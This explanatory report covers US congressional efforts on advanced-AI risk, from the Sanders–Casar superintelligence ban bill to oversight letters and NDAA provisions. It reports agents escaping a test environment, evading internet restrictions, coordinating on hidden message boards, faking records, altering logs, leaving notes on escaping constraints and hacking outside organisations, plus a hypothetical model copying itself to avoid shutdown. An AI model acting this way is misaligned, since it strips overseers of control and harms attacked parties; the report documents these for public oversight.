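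Sanders and Casar call the pause temporary, but it has no end date, and few government departments are ever fully staffed. How long the pause lasted would depend more on who controlled Congress and the presidency than on how safe AI had become. The Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund the department. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who would write weak rules.

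### An obedient genius and a disobedient clerk

The sponsors have described superintelligence in several ways, and whether each of two imaginary AI models would count depends on the wording. Heron does better than people at most kinds of intellectual work, from tax law to chemistry, and always shuts down when told to. Wren can do little more than run a warehouse, but it copies itself to other computers to avoid being switched off.

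| Wording | Covers Heron? | Covers Wren? |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, September 3 | Yes | Yes, because it bans systems that subvert shutdown commands |
| Summary, September 3 | Yes | No, but the department would oversee removal of the ability |
| Bill text, September 23 | Yes | Not as superintelligence |
| Sanders's post on X: a mind "smarter than any human" and able to operate "beyond our control" | Probably not | No |
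| Casar's interview: AI beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off" | No | Only if nobody can stop it |

Casar gave his definition of superintelligence in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The definition describes the danger he fears, but the bill he sponsors would also ban a superintelligent machine that does everything people tell it to.

There are still two reasonable arguments for banning Heron. A model that obeys in every test may stop obeying later, when it is more capable or has more to gain. And an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to its owner, which is the danger Sanders first raised. In June 2026 he had introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press. A ban on both kinds of superintelligence fits his arguments about both wealth and control.

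Wren couldn't overthrow a government, so it isn't superintelligent under the September 23 text. The pause and the approval process would still apply to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It might also have what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on any system that can deceive people could outlaw models that companies already have. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors.

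Lieu's Kill Switch Act, by contrast, could apply to Wren if the model were expensive enough, but it would not prohibit an obedient model, however capable.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence between the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and the later text. The summary included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to AGI. On the day the summary was published, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would arguably have banned a product that had just gone on sale. The later text requires a system to exceed people in most tasks. It also adds the "destruction" of humanity to disempowerment, and so refers to something like extinction, which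 the summary did not.

### Objections and replies

The technology blogger Ganglani (2026) objects in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would send people to prison for building something nobody can yet define. He thinks a narrow model that can design a pathogen might count as superintelligent, because a system needs to meet only one of the definition's two alternatives. That is probably wrong, since designing a pathogen is not the same as planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Such a model would more likely fall under the clause on precursors.

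But he is right that the wording is loose for a criminal law. "Most domains or tasks" depends on who lists the tasks, and "human" performance could mean an average person's or an expert's, so the same model could be superintelligent on one reading and legal on another. Casar replied to worries about the bill's reach by saying that it would not pause all AI systems. The 10²⁵ threshold gives companies a clear line for the pause, but the permanent ban has no equivalent. Ganglani considers every current model far below superintelligence, though Brockman's comment about Astra suggests that developers may soon need to know exactly where the ban begins.

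Enforcement has a similar difficulty, which Ganglani calls "a forecasting problem". Developers don't know everything a model can do until they have trained it, and by then they may have committed the crime. The sponsors' answer is to have the department review plans in advance and monitor systems at every stage. That would help, though officials would have to predict a model's abilities from its plan, which its own developers can't do reliably. The power to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence is the least reassuring part, because a system that could disempower humanity might do so before the department could intervene.

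The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, argued on the day of the announcement that the bill would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that such AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He said the benefits were already tangible, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and he wanted safety research to continue alongside development. Casar also hoped for "medical breakthroughs" but thought that a pause on the most advanced systems would still allow them.

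Both are partly right. AI's current benefits come from existing models, so a pause on development need not take them away. But some of the discoveries Castro hopes for may require better models, and delaying those would harm patients. The July breach showed that agents can escape a test, but not that they could end humanity. Some people who build AI think that greater danger is real. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in his own name, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also backed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

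The sponsors have answered the objection about China more often than any other, but less completely. Castro argued that China would keep developing advanced AI and gain a decisive lead, while the underlying risks remained. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Casar compared the plan to nuclear nonproliferation.

Reagan's example supports negotiating with a rival but not pausing first, because neither he nor Gorbachev gave up his missiles before the other had agreed to do the same. The bill's pause would start immediately, whatever China did, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an imperfect model, since it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while a ban on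 superintelligence would have to bind everyone.

Castro's argument also has a gap, because a lead in AI is an advantage only if the leader can control what it builds. If Sanders is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the United States would gain nothing by building one before China. Their disagreement about China therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence can be controlled. Castro has the stronger argument about AI that is advanced but controllable, which the pause would also stop.

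### Voters and politicians

On September 9, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, which paraphrased the question, reported that 68% would support a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, while 25% would oppose it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

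The results came out a day after Coxon's post, so most respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of it. The paraphrase of the poll question does not mention China, prison or lost medical research. If the question itself didn't either, the poll measured support before people had heard arguments against the idea, and that support would probably fall in a real campaign. Still, majority support among Republicans is striking for a proposal from two of the most prominent progressives in Congress.

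In August, before the bill existed, reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Others in Congress offered milder plans. On the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Its federal guidelines for deploying AI agents safely would be voluntary, Common Dreams noted. Casar rejected voluntary rules in general, saying that letting companies set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took a position closer to that of Sanders and Casar. Semafor reported that he wanted certification of new models, criminal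 penalties for companies and a new federal agency. On September 23 he called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, but did not call for a ban.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, also did not support the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

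Sanders's best-known Republican ally on AI was Steve Bannon, who attended a conference on the subject with him in September but is not a member of Congress. That week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was not talking about the bill, but his remark conflicted with its aim of banning superintelligence. Sanders said that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

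The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and the Republican Congress is very unlikely to pass it before it lapses in January. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, but they would first need the support of many Democrats who have so far avoided the question. They would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

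## Work in committees, forums, task forces and caucuses

AI bills in Congress, including the one by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, normally have to get through a committee. Members have also set up forums, task forces and caucuses to learn about AI or to press colleagues to act on it. Running one takes months, so members who do probably care about the subject. But these groups work by compromise, and several meet in private, so it is often hard to tell which danger a particular member had in mind.

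The groups differ mainly in what they can make other people do:

| Body | Example | Who sets it up | Can it issue subpoenas? | Can it send bills to the full chamber? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Any members who want one | No | No |
| Task force | House AI task force, 2024 | Usually party leaders | No | No |
| Issue caucus | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, 2026 | Any members who want one | No | No |
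| Select committee | House committee on China | A vote of the chamber | Usually | Only if the chamber allows it |
| Standing committee | Senate Commerce Committee | The chamber's permanent rules | Yes | Yes |

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Without one, a company can decide how much to tell members of Congress.

Ted Lieu joined an issue caucus and won the chair of the House Democratic Caucus in the same week of November 2026. An issue caucus is a group of members interested in one subject, while the House Democratic Caucus consists of all the Democrats in the House.

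### The Senate's session on doomsday

Chuck Schumer began gathering a group of senators to work on AI before Sam Altman testified in May 2023. Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich joined him, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The four, two from each party, then ran the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with executives, researchers and advocates. The December 6, 2023 session was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

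Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, which later commented on Mitt Romney's framework, wanted the senators to take doomsday literally. In his written statement, Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued as follows:

1. Developers will probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. It won't stop at the human level, just as chess programs didn't.
2. Developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody understands why they do what they do.
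3. Nobody therefore knows how to make such a system want what people want.
4. People have wiped out many other species without hating them, because their goals conflicted with what those species needed. A smarter system whose goals conflicted with ours could do the same to us.

Bourgon concluded that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He granted that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat, and he thought the problem was solvable, though solving it might take several generations.

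The weakest part of Bourgon's argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. If nobody can choose a system's goals, those goals might conflict with ours, but they might also be harmless or easy to satisfy. He wrote that loss of control "will result", which is much stronger than saying that nobody can rule it out. His claim that humanity is "nowhere near" a solution was MIRI's own assessment, though MIRI had spent more than a decade on the problem.

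He asked for a federal office that could license the most advanced AI, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. He also pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of their safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any, which could give them a reason to run fewer.

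Hodan Omaar of ITIF, the think tank that later opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, argued against this way of thinking in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which she thought polarized the debate and made developers look reckless. She did not deny that advanced AI could in theory end humanity through accidents, misuse or disruption of the nuclear balance between countries.

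Her main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it opened, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and Omaar wrote that halting physics research over such a fear would have been misguided.

The comparison offers limited reassurance, because nobody can check the fear about superintelligence against nature as physicists could check the fear about black holes. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with more energy than the collider's for billions of years. Omaar argued more convincingly that lawmakers should fund research that would help settle how dangerous AI is, since experts disagree and lawmakers can't tell who is right. Don Beyer started from the same disagreement when he argued that Congress could not ignore even a small chance of extinction.

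She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define AGI, design tests for it and prepare a response plan in case anyone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. If Bourgon's argument is right, this plan would come too late, because the institute could detect dangerous AI only once it exists. But a licensing office would need the same tests, so they would be useful even to someone who agreed with Bourgon.

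The senators met in private, so the public can't know which of the two persuaded them.

### The roadmap and Mike Rounds's part in it

The four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap called "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence". Their best-known recommendation was for Congress to raise spending on AI outside defense to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. Jalonick (2024), of the Associated Press, instead reported the figure as at least $32 billion over three years.

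The roadmap has few explicit guardrails, according to IAPP. It mostly asks committees to examine how existing rules apply to AI and to write any new laws in the normal way. Roll Call found that the roadmap and the material published with it mentioned existential risk only once, in a remark that some people at one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI might "cause severe harm". Others were more optimistic. By the two-question test, this is a vague, relayed warning, since "severe harm" could fall far short of extinction. Bourgon had told the senators that extinction was the most likely outcome.

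One reason may be that all four senators had to agree on the text. Senators of both parties can easily support research funding, but a sentence about extinction would have led people to ask what they planned to do about it. Leaving the matter to committees also meant that several chairs would have to take it up separately. A few members were dissatisfied, including Mitt Romney, who had sent the four his own framework on extreme risks a month earlier.

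Rounds helped run a forum on doomsday scenarios, but his own public warning was about "bad guys" using AI to create pandemics, which is misuse. His role in the forum does not show that he feared doomsday, because the forums covered many subjects and an organizer can invite a speaker out of curiosity or fairness.

His remarks after another closed meeting suggest he was more concerned about a lack of expertise. According to Kiowa County Press, he said several agencies and Senate committees would have to learn about AI quickly. He passed on a suggestion that one body could gather experts from universities and the national laboratories to advise them "committee-by-committee". The roadmap's plan to work through the committees is consistent with this. Rounds deserves some credit for giving people like Bourgon a chance to speak to senators of both parties, but there is no public sign that he came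 to share their fear.

### The House task force of 2024

Jay Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024. Lieu had signed the statement on extinction, and Beyer, another task force member, wanted to keep existential risk on the agenda. Their involvement made it one of the likelier official groups in Congress to take up loss of control that year.

Its final report, published that December, instead emphasized regulation by existing agencies in their own fields. Lieu later acknowledged that the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, so it can't have considered the kind of loss of control that occurred in July 2026, when an agent carried out a long task on its own and left its test environment.

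The report's timing partly explains this. In mid-2024 Lieu was still studying misuse, which is a simpler danger to describe. The task force also needed Lieu and Obernolte to agree. But it helped produce a group of members who knew the subject and each other. Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer all worked on AI bills or letters in 2026, sometimes together and sometimes on opposite sides.

### A letter about hackers, May 2026

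Letters are useful evidence because the signers put specific questions in writing and often publish the answers, though any member can write one and the recipient can ignore it.

On May 13, 2026, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House sent a letter on AI to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter, according to MeriTalk.

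Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), was about Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed members at the roundtable in April. They noted that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% had no fix yet when Anthropic announced the model. They asked for a plan to sort through reports of such flaws, repair the software and give trusted defenders early access to the model. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

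Most of this concerns misuse, because the members feared that criminals or China would get hold of the same abilities. In the sixth of their seven requests, they went further and asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, including in AI research itself. They warned that models might help to develop their successors and "materially shorten the time" for officials to respond. People who fear loss of control often worry about this acceleration, but the members treated it as a reason to guard models against theft and to react faster, and did not suggest that a model might stop obeying.

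They also listed emergencies that Cairncross should plan for, such as the theft of a model, unauthorized access to one, and the release of a powerful model without safeguards. Every emergency on the list involves a person doing something wrong rather than a model breaking out by itself. OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet restrictions on May 26, less than two weeks after the members wrote.

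Lieu, Beyer, Bill Foster and Raja Krishnamoorthi signed the letter, and all four had warned elsewhere of deception, loss of control or extinction. Like the Trahan and Beyer letter in September, it reflects what they could get colleagues to endorse rather than the full extent of their fears.

### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, members asked about loss of control much more directly. On August 3, Representatives Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They wanted to know how its models had got around their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

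A week later Casar's office sent three letters. In the first, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They called the breaches a possible "canary in the coal mine" and urged Congress to act before "a much larger catastrophe". They also warned that AI could put millions of Americans out of work. The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Casar and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organizations without the company's knowledge, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

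Matsui and Casar led the letter to OpenAI, which has 23 questions and 29 signers, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The signers asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the breach and reply by August 24. They described a danger to national security and did not mention extinction. But they wrote of a "rogue AI model" that might have acted "in defiance of human commands", and in several questions they asked about loss of control in the strict sense, meaning whether people could still stop and correct the system.

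OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Two days later Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed what was missing. The table shows four of the questions most relevant to control and his complaints about the answers (Casar 2026).

| No. | What the members asked | Casar's complaint on September 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Would OpenAI keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had put guardrails in place? | No answer |
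| 12 | What was the agent's objective, and did it reason about avoiding detection or shutdown? | OpenAI had not released the agent's instructions or how it was scored |
| 13 | How often in the past year had an internal model acted outside its authorized boundary? | No answer |
| 15 | Had any model tried to undermine OpenAI's control over future models, for instance by leaving them notes? | None listed |

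Question 15 is probably the most alarming one that members of Congress have asked an AI company. It is based on a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Casar may have left it off his list because OpenAI had answered it, or because the list was only a selection. The signers may not have believed the report, but they took it seriously enough to ask for every such instance.

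Most of the facts from the exchange came from outside investigators. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, limited access to its records. According to Casar's summary of the published reports, about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, but the tests continued. Investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs, and no agent alerted a human.

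If those findings are right, the agents hid what they were doing, which is one of the four kinds of incident in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. The bill might still not have applied, because it excludes testing. Casar thought the investigation was too narrow. The investigators had six days of supervised access to records from June 26 to July 13, so they could not study the message boards that agents had started using in May.

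Casar also found Anthropic's reply inadequate, for similar reasons. He gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

Casar could not enforce his deadlines. Members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Those decisions belonged to Johnson and Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and favored what he described as a light-touch framework. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee, was in a stronger position when he sent OpenAI 16 questions of his own in September.

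### The election and Ted Lieu's new post

Democrats will no longer face that obstacle when the 120th Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, because they won both chambers in the election of November 3, 2026 and will control the committees and their subpoenas. They gained almost 50 House seats, according to a NewsNation report quoted in Political Wire's *Jeffries to Lead Largest Democratic Caucus in Decades* (2026), and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker. Representative Pete Aguilar, a California Democrat and the incoming majority whip, gave the party's total as "at least 260" of the 435 seats in a post reproduced in The Big Picture's *Our Wins Of The Week* (2026).

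Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026). The party won races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. Ending debate usually takes 60 votes, so an AI bill would still need some Republican support.

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership, on November 18. He ran unopposed and won by acclamation, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). He had been vice chair and takes over in January, according to Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026).

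As caucus chair, Lieu will run the party's meetings and help shape its public message. He won't be able to schedule a vote on the Kill Switch Act or subpoena OpenAI, but he will regularly meet the people who can. He will probably be the highest-ranking House member to have signed a statement on extinction from AI. He was promoted from vice chair unopposed, so his colleagues did not necessarily choose him for his views on AI. In his post on X about the election, Lieu promised to fight for American families and did not mention AI. Aguilar, in his post, listed lower costs, healthcare and corruption as the party's agenda.

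AI was a bigger issue in the Senate leadership contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men and named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new majority, alongside affordability and accountability. He wanted the next leader to have a plan for regulating AI on the first day. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to keep them from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". Hickenlooper was himself warning of loss of control, though he also listed inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism among his worries.

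### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On the day of Hickenlooper's letter, George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides' office describes it as the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Its founding members, including the three co-chairs, were 21 Democrats and eight Republicans.

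Smalley called the Republican share notable because the White House steadily opposed regulating AI. Three of the eight Republicans, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore, represent Utah, Romney's home state. Six of the ten members who signed the Trahan and Beyer letter also joined, but only one of them, Obernolte, is a Republican.

The caucus has five aims:

- to develop AI safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones
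- to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members soon after a serious incident
- to keep congressional offices informed and connect them with experts
- to raise public awareness of AI safety
- to help shape federal policy and give members outside the main committees a part in it

The founders named loss of control as a danger in their announcement, which few earlier joint statements in Congress had done, but they did not mention extinction. The caucus's one-page summary, as Smalley quotes it, also warns of misuse, saying that AI tools have reduced the skill needed for hacking and that attackers could threaten infrastructure and banks. A member could join out of concern about hackers alone, so membership is weak evidence that a member fears loss of control.

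The second aim is the most original. After the July breach, members spent weeks sending OpenAI separate letters, some with the same questions. A caucus could arrange one briefing for everyone within days, but it could not make OpenAI attend or hand over its logs. The company might also prefer a friendly briefing to sworn testimony.

The members disagree about what to do next. Whitesides said that the debate was too often between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" and called this a false choice. Casar wants to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development, but he does not want to ban all AI, so he could agree with Whitesides. He and Obernolte, both founding members, would have trouble agreeing on a bill, because Obernolte opposed a new federal agency and Casar's bill would create a department.

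The promise to endorse bipartisan bills avoids part of this dispute, because Casar's bill has no Republican sponsor. But there are also rival bills from within the caucus. The emergency powers in Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's Kill Switch Act overlap with those in Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The caucus could endorse both bills and leave the conflict to the committees, but getting the sponsors to settle it first would be more useful.

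### The case for a select committee

Several Democrats wanted a body with more power than a caucus. In the House, Foster and Lieu led the push for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it, according to LaCasse.

In the Senate, Ruben Gallego wrote to John Thune and Schumer in September, asking for a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. In *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office linked the request to Jacob Coxon's resignation and Coxon's warning that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Gallego was relaying Coxon's warning, but he named the danger more clearly than he did in the remarks reporters quoted that month. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar proposal on September 29. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select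 Committee on AI* that Luján thought Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology.

Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could keep a "constant spotlight on AI" and position Democrats as the party that Americans trust. The second reason is partisan and could make Republicans less willing to join a committee that Gallego and Luján wanted to be bipartisan.

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed a single committee with members from both chambers to deal with AI that automates AI research. A joint committee would save the House and the Senate from questioning the same companies twice. But it would need the agreement of leaders in both chambers and would intrude on the jurisdiction of existing committees in each.

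That intrusion is the main obstacle, because a committee's jurisdiction, the range of subjects it handles, gives its members much of their influence. LaCasse reports that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could be hard to win over. Many committees do, and the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act alone went to three in the House. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, said he would look to Energy and Commerce for direction on AI, according to the Miami Herald.

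Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for AI in October 2026 that includes a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If she becomes chair of the Commerce Committee in January, a select committee would be studying a subject on which she was already trying to write a law.

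The objection is partly practical. Most select committees can't send bills to the floor, so a standing committee would have to study the subject again before anything could pass. The House select committee on China, for example, has no power to write laws, but Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda used its June 2025 hearing to raise loss of control, which committees with broader duties had rarely discussed.

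Supporters answer that a select committee would help the other committees. Hickenlooper wrote that it could "complement" their work, much as the body of experts that Rounds mentioned would have advised each committee. It could also collect evidence for any committee to use, starting with the logs that OpenAI had declined to release. But a standing committee's new chair could also subpoena those logs, without waiting for the chamber to create a select committee.

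The better argument for a select committee is that its members would have no other subject. The standing committees will have plenty to investigate in January. Every November 23 entry in Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned technology investigations was about the chipmaker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company's conduct and of the Commerce Department, which enforces controls on chip exports. An inquiry into chip exports, though relevant to AI policy, would not establish why 1,200 agents had ignored their instructions.

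On November 20, Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The new House and Senate can't vote to create their own select committees until they convene in January.

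## Provisions that became law

Congress has enacted three provisions that concern human extinction, AI in nuclear launches, or AGI. All three became law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and none of them requires an AI company to do anything. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make AI companies test their models, shut them down on command or stop short of superintelligence.

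| Provision | Became law | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | December 2022 | Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Assess threats to civilization and report to Congress every 10 years |
| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act | December 2024 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific; it states a policy on AI and nuclear weapons |
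| Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | December 2025 | Department of Defense | Set up a committee on advanced AI and report by January 31, 2027 |

### Extinction in the U.S. Code

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act came from Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who left Congress in January 2023, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Their stand-alone bill reached the Senate's calendar on December 13, 2022, but advanced no further, according to the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The Congressional Record (2022) contains an October 11 amendment, under Portman's name, to add an act of the same title to the defense bill. President Biden signed the defense act, which included the measure, on December 23, 2022.

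The amendment came seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the Act can't be a response to the warnings that followed. The Act's definitions don't name AI, but its text in the U.S. Code covers "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. This could include misuse of AI as an intentional threat and loss of control as an accidental one.

The wording on extinction became weaker before enactment. An early text of the stand-alone bill, which the U.S. Congress printed with later deletions marked, defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could gravely harm civilization worldwide "or lead to human extinction". The enacted definition omits the phrase about extinction and adds the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that brought down the power grid could therefore qualify even if everyone survived it. Extinction remains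 only in the separate definition of existential risk.

The Act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including the president's national security adviser and the director of the Geological Survey. Under the U.S. Code, their first report was due within a year, and another is due every 10 years after that. According to Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, the department has published its first assessment.

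The next report is due in December 2033, which will be too late if the developers Jacob Coxon described are right about the end of this decade. Even if they are wrong, ten years is a long time between reports, given that AI went from ChatGPT to agents that break into other companies in less than four years.

### From a ban on automated launches to a statement of policy

Don Beyer and Ken Buck in the House and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in the Senate also backed the nuclear bill that Ted Lieu introduced in April 2023. Its ban on federal money for launches without "meaningful human control" would have been binding, because officials cannot legally spend money in ways Congress has forbidden.

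Lieu then tried to put the requirement into the defense bill. Kasperowicz reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* that his amendment had support from both parties and that senior military leaders said they already followed the principle. That made the amendment easy to support, but it would have changed little unless a later administration wanted to abandon the practice.

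In 2024 Lieu worked with Sara Jacobs on another version, and that December Congress enacted section 1638. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the central sentence, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". They include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which means a weapon may not be launched merely because nobody stopped a machine from launching it.

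Section 1638 is much weaker than Lieu's bill. It has no funding ban, penalty or reporting duty, and it uses "should" where a prohibition would use "may not". ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its heading as "Sense of Congress", a form Congress normally uses for opinions with no legal effect. The text is also worded as the policy of the United States, which gives members something firmer to cite in a dispute with the Pentagon, but a court would have little to enforce.

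Supporters have described the section more strongly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said it directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", which is close to the wording of Lieu's bill but not the law. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from the advocacy group Encode, claims that the section "ensures" human control. Encode also says it helped develop key aspects of the section with the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, so it is hard to know how much of the final wording came from Lieu and Jacobs.

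The policy also leaves a gap related to one of Richard Blumenthal's fears from 2023, a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. An early-warning system that uses AI could mistake a satellite launch for a missile and recommend retaliation. If the president believed the warning and officers carried out the order by hand, a person would have acted at every step. Encode confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning. Lieu's bill might have had the same gap, unless "meaningful" control requires that people have the time and information to check the system's output.

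The principle was hardly controversial by the end of 2024. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that Biden and China had both backed it. Section 1638 is still the closest any of Lieu's AI warnings has come to becoming law.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act deals with more advanced AI than either of the earlier provisions. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the secretary of defense had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They have to:

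- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modeled on the brain
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AGI, and propose defenses
- plan how the department will oversee advanced AI, including "the capability for humans to override" it

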